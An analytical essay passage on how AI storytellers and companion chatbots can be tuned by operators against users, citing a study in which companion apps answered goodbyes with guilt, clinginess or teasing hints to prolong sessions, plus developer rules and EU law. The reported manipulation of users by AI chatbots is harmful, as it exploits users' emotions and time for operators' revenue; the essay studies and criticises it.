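score = (1 − *w*) × rating/5 + *w* × minutes/50

The explanation scores highest until *w* reaches 1/3, and the errand scores highest above that. The errand looks like an ordinary scene, so the student can't tell whether the designer wanted a change of pace or the operator wanted another half hour.

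### What an operator could adjust

A Microsoft patent application describes a storytelling system that would keep a map of a game's events, choices and outcomes, follow the player through it, and use generative models to add or alter paths, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's new patent wants Xbox games to rewrite themselves as you play* (2026). The system would track how players explore, which characters they return to and how they treat particular places and objects, and it could estimate their emotions from facial features and other signals. If a player kept talking to a minor character, that character could get a larger storyline. A small cave that held the player's attention could grow into a dungeon with its own quests.

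Microsoft says this makes players co-creators, and it could if the system's objective is the player's enjoyment. But a record of which character a player likes best also identifies the character most likely to persuade that player to stay another hour or buy something. TechSpot reported on a separate Microsoft patent for in-game advertising triggered by boss fights, loading screens and cutscenes. Its article on the story patent doesn't connect the two, and the story patent application doesn't commit Microsoft to using the technology in a game.

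### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The best evidence that such systems can already serve operators against users' wishes comes from companion apps, in which a language model plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so longer use brings in more money. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said farewell in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye clearly signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

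Researchers audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none.

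The audit doesn't prove that companies asked for these replies. Character.ai advertises millions of user-made characters, so a clingy farewell could come from the character's writer or from a language model imitating clingy people in fiction. Flourish supports the researchers' view that an app's purpose matters, but it is only one app and differs from the others in several ways.

An experiment with 1,161 people tested whether the replies work. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie, then sent a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the averages after Jessie's reply.

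| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that she never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Begs the user to stay because she exists only for them | 42 | 0.93 |

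All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the plain goodbye. Curiosity explained the difference for the reply that hinted at one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. An operator who treats minutes as a measure of enjoyment would count these people as satisfied.

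The effects are small in absolute terms, at most about 82 extra seconds, and the participants were paid volunteers who had no history with Jessie. The comparison also somewhat favours the manipulative replies, because a plain goodbye closes a conversation, while "one more thing" invites an answer even between people. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. A manager rewarded for longer sessions could therefore lose its operator subscribers.

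### Three claims to authority

Designers have a legitimate say in any story that a player chooses to enter. Nobody expects a novelist to change an ending because one reader asks, and someone who starts a horror story has agreed to dread and probably to a bad end. If the manager could do only what the player wanted at each moment, there would be no tragedies and very little suspense. But the agreement covers only what a reasonable player would expect from that kind of story. A player of *Anchorhead* accepts that the vagrant may lie about the family's past, but not that he may try to sell the player a subscription.

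Operators have a claim because they build the product, pay for it and are responsible for it. A cooking app may refuse to discuss football, and a game studio may decide that its story will have no romance. OpenAI defends this freedom by arguing that developers who restrict their users too heavily will lose out to competitors. The argument works only for restrictions that users notice. De Freitas and colleagues found that people reacted most harshly to needy or coercive farewells, but the farewell that kept people longest was a hint of one more thing to come, which was neither needy nor coercive.

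Players can reasonably object to a storyteller that works against them, because it may have data on what frightens them and whom they trust, and they can't inspect its objective. Defenders of strong stories can reply that fiction routinely works against players, as when a villain lies or, in Little Red Riding Hood, the wolf reaches the grandmother first.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the harm falls on a character or on the player. A designer can impose almost any harm on a character, such as a hunter losing to a wolf, because the player signed up for that. But the designer needs the player's agreement to do something that harms the player, such as having a character beg them at midnight to keep playing when they need sleep. On this view, operators may limit what a storyteller offers without asking anyone, but may not turn it against the people who use it.

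### What model developers allow

The companies that make language models now publish rules on this conflict, and these rules matter because many storytellers run on their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system instructions come next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build on the model, or operators in the sense used here) and then those from users. Defaults that context alone can change come last.

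Developers can keep an assistant on one subject, steer customers away from a competitor's products, or have it argue one side of a political question. They can also override the default of honesty with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI's usage policies still forbid some deception. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot named Fred to deflect if users ask which model it runs on, and Fred should comply. When a restriction would mislead users, the model should normally mention it in broad terms, unless the developer has marked it as confidential.

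The root rules still protect users. The model must not encourage self-harm, give out private information about people, or enter a relationship that weakens the user's desire for human company. It also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other model provider. That rule doesn't cover the developer's revenue, and one of OpenAI's examples is a bot that sells cars. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

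In role-play, OpenAI wants the model to take on the part without insisting on an objective point of view. OpenAI doesn't count an invented statement as a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, so a model playing a murder suspect in a detective story can falsely deny the crime.

By default the model should answer a goodbye with a goodbye, but a developer can override this because the default has only user-level authority. The root rules would probably still forbid Jessie's plea that she exists only for the user, which closely resembles OpenAI's own example of a forbidden claim to a special connection. The hint of one more thing is harder to classify. OpenAI pledges not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, but a developer could call the hint a cliffhanger. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company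 intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise covers OpenAI's own aims and doesn't settle what a developer may ask for.

Anthropic sets different limits for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the interests of the company itself, the operators who build on its models, and the users. Operators can narrow what Claude does, but they cannot remove certain protections for users. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. If a life is at risk, it should refer them to emergency services. It should not manipulate users against their own interests by creating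 false urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them.

Jessie's plea exploits emotions and her grabbing the user's arm is a kind of threat, so an operator couldn't tell Claude to use either to keep a user who wants to leave. "One more thing" is a cliffhanger if Jessie has something to tell the user, but a trick if she doesn't. Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. This rule doesn't apply when a player's detective accuses a suspect of being a machine, because that is part of the story, but it does apply when a player stops and wonders whether a person is typing the replies.

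These rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. An operator who dislikes either company's rules can instead use a model with downloadable weights.

### The legal line

Operators in the European Union can't avoid Article 5 of the AI Act by changing models. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A parallel ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or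 a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most steering in stories. A hint that sends a player to the observatory changes a decision but harms nobody. Jessie's hint of one more thing changed behaviour in the experiment and may well be manipulative, but 82 seconds of extra chat is not significant harm. The case would be stronger against an app that kept a depressed user awake night after night, or talked a teenager out of seeing friends. Lack of intent to distort the user's behaviour would not be a complete defence, because the effect can be enough.

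The law and the developers' rules therefore differ in scope. Anthropic's rule against manipulation doesn't require a minimum level of harm, so it can apply to a single farewell, but Anthropic can rewrite it. Article 5 applies regardless of which model an operator uses, but only to serious cases.

### A learner who tries to leave the room

Suppose a hospital buys a training story in which a trainee nurse has to tell an angry father about a mistake in his daughter's treatment. Halfway through the conversation, the trainee types that they walk out. The AI storyteller has the father step in front of the door.

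The manager could block the exit for any of four reasons, and the father's words and movements could be identical in each case. Wanting the scene to reach its climax is a weak reason, because the trainee came to learn, unlike someone who bought a drama and agreed to uncomfortable scenes for its sake. The player's enjoyment is an even weaker reason, since the trainee has just shown that they aren't enjoying the scene. The accepted purpose is a good reason, because staying in a difficult conversation may be the skill the trainee came to practise. OpenAI similarly wants a maths tutor to keep giving hints when a student demands the full solution. If the manager blocks the exit because the vendor charges by the minute, it uses the trainee's time to serve the vendor's interest.

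The most important question is whether blocking the door stops only the character or also the trainee. If a stop button still works, the father blocking the door is a plot event. If the trainee types "I need to stop now" and the father blocks the door again, the system has treated the trainee's request as the character's move, and no lesson justifies that. In a story that runs through a single text box, "I'm leaving" can mean that the character is leaving the scene or that the trainee wants to stop, so the system should ask which the trainee meant.

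What the trainee agreed to also matters. A trainee who knew beforehand that some scenes would be hard to leave has accepted that restriction as part of the exercise. Agreement means less when an employer requires the course, because the trainee could lose the job by refusing. A hospital may still require training, but its authority covers the lesson, not extras the vendor adds to lengthen the session.

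It also matters whether the block teaches anything. If the father becomes violent, a nurse should leave and call for help, and a story that always bars the door would teach the opposite. A manager designed to teach should let trainees leave once they have handled several such conversations well, while one designed to lengthen sessions would keep blocking them. An auditor could also use the logs to compare how often the manager blocks experienced and inexperienced trainees, without seeing its objective.

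Finally, the trainee's state and age could make a sound exercise harmful. A scene that others find merely awkward might badly hurt a trainee who has recently lost a child, and a good manager would release them early. Reading distress from the trainee's face, as described for players in Microsoft's application, would be legally risky in the European Union, because Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer emotions from such signals at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The hospital would do better to give the trainee a button to leave the scene.
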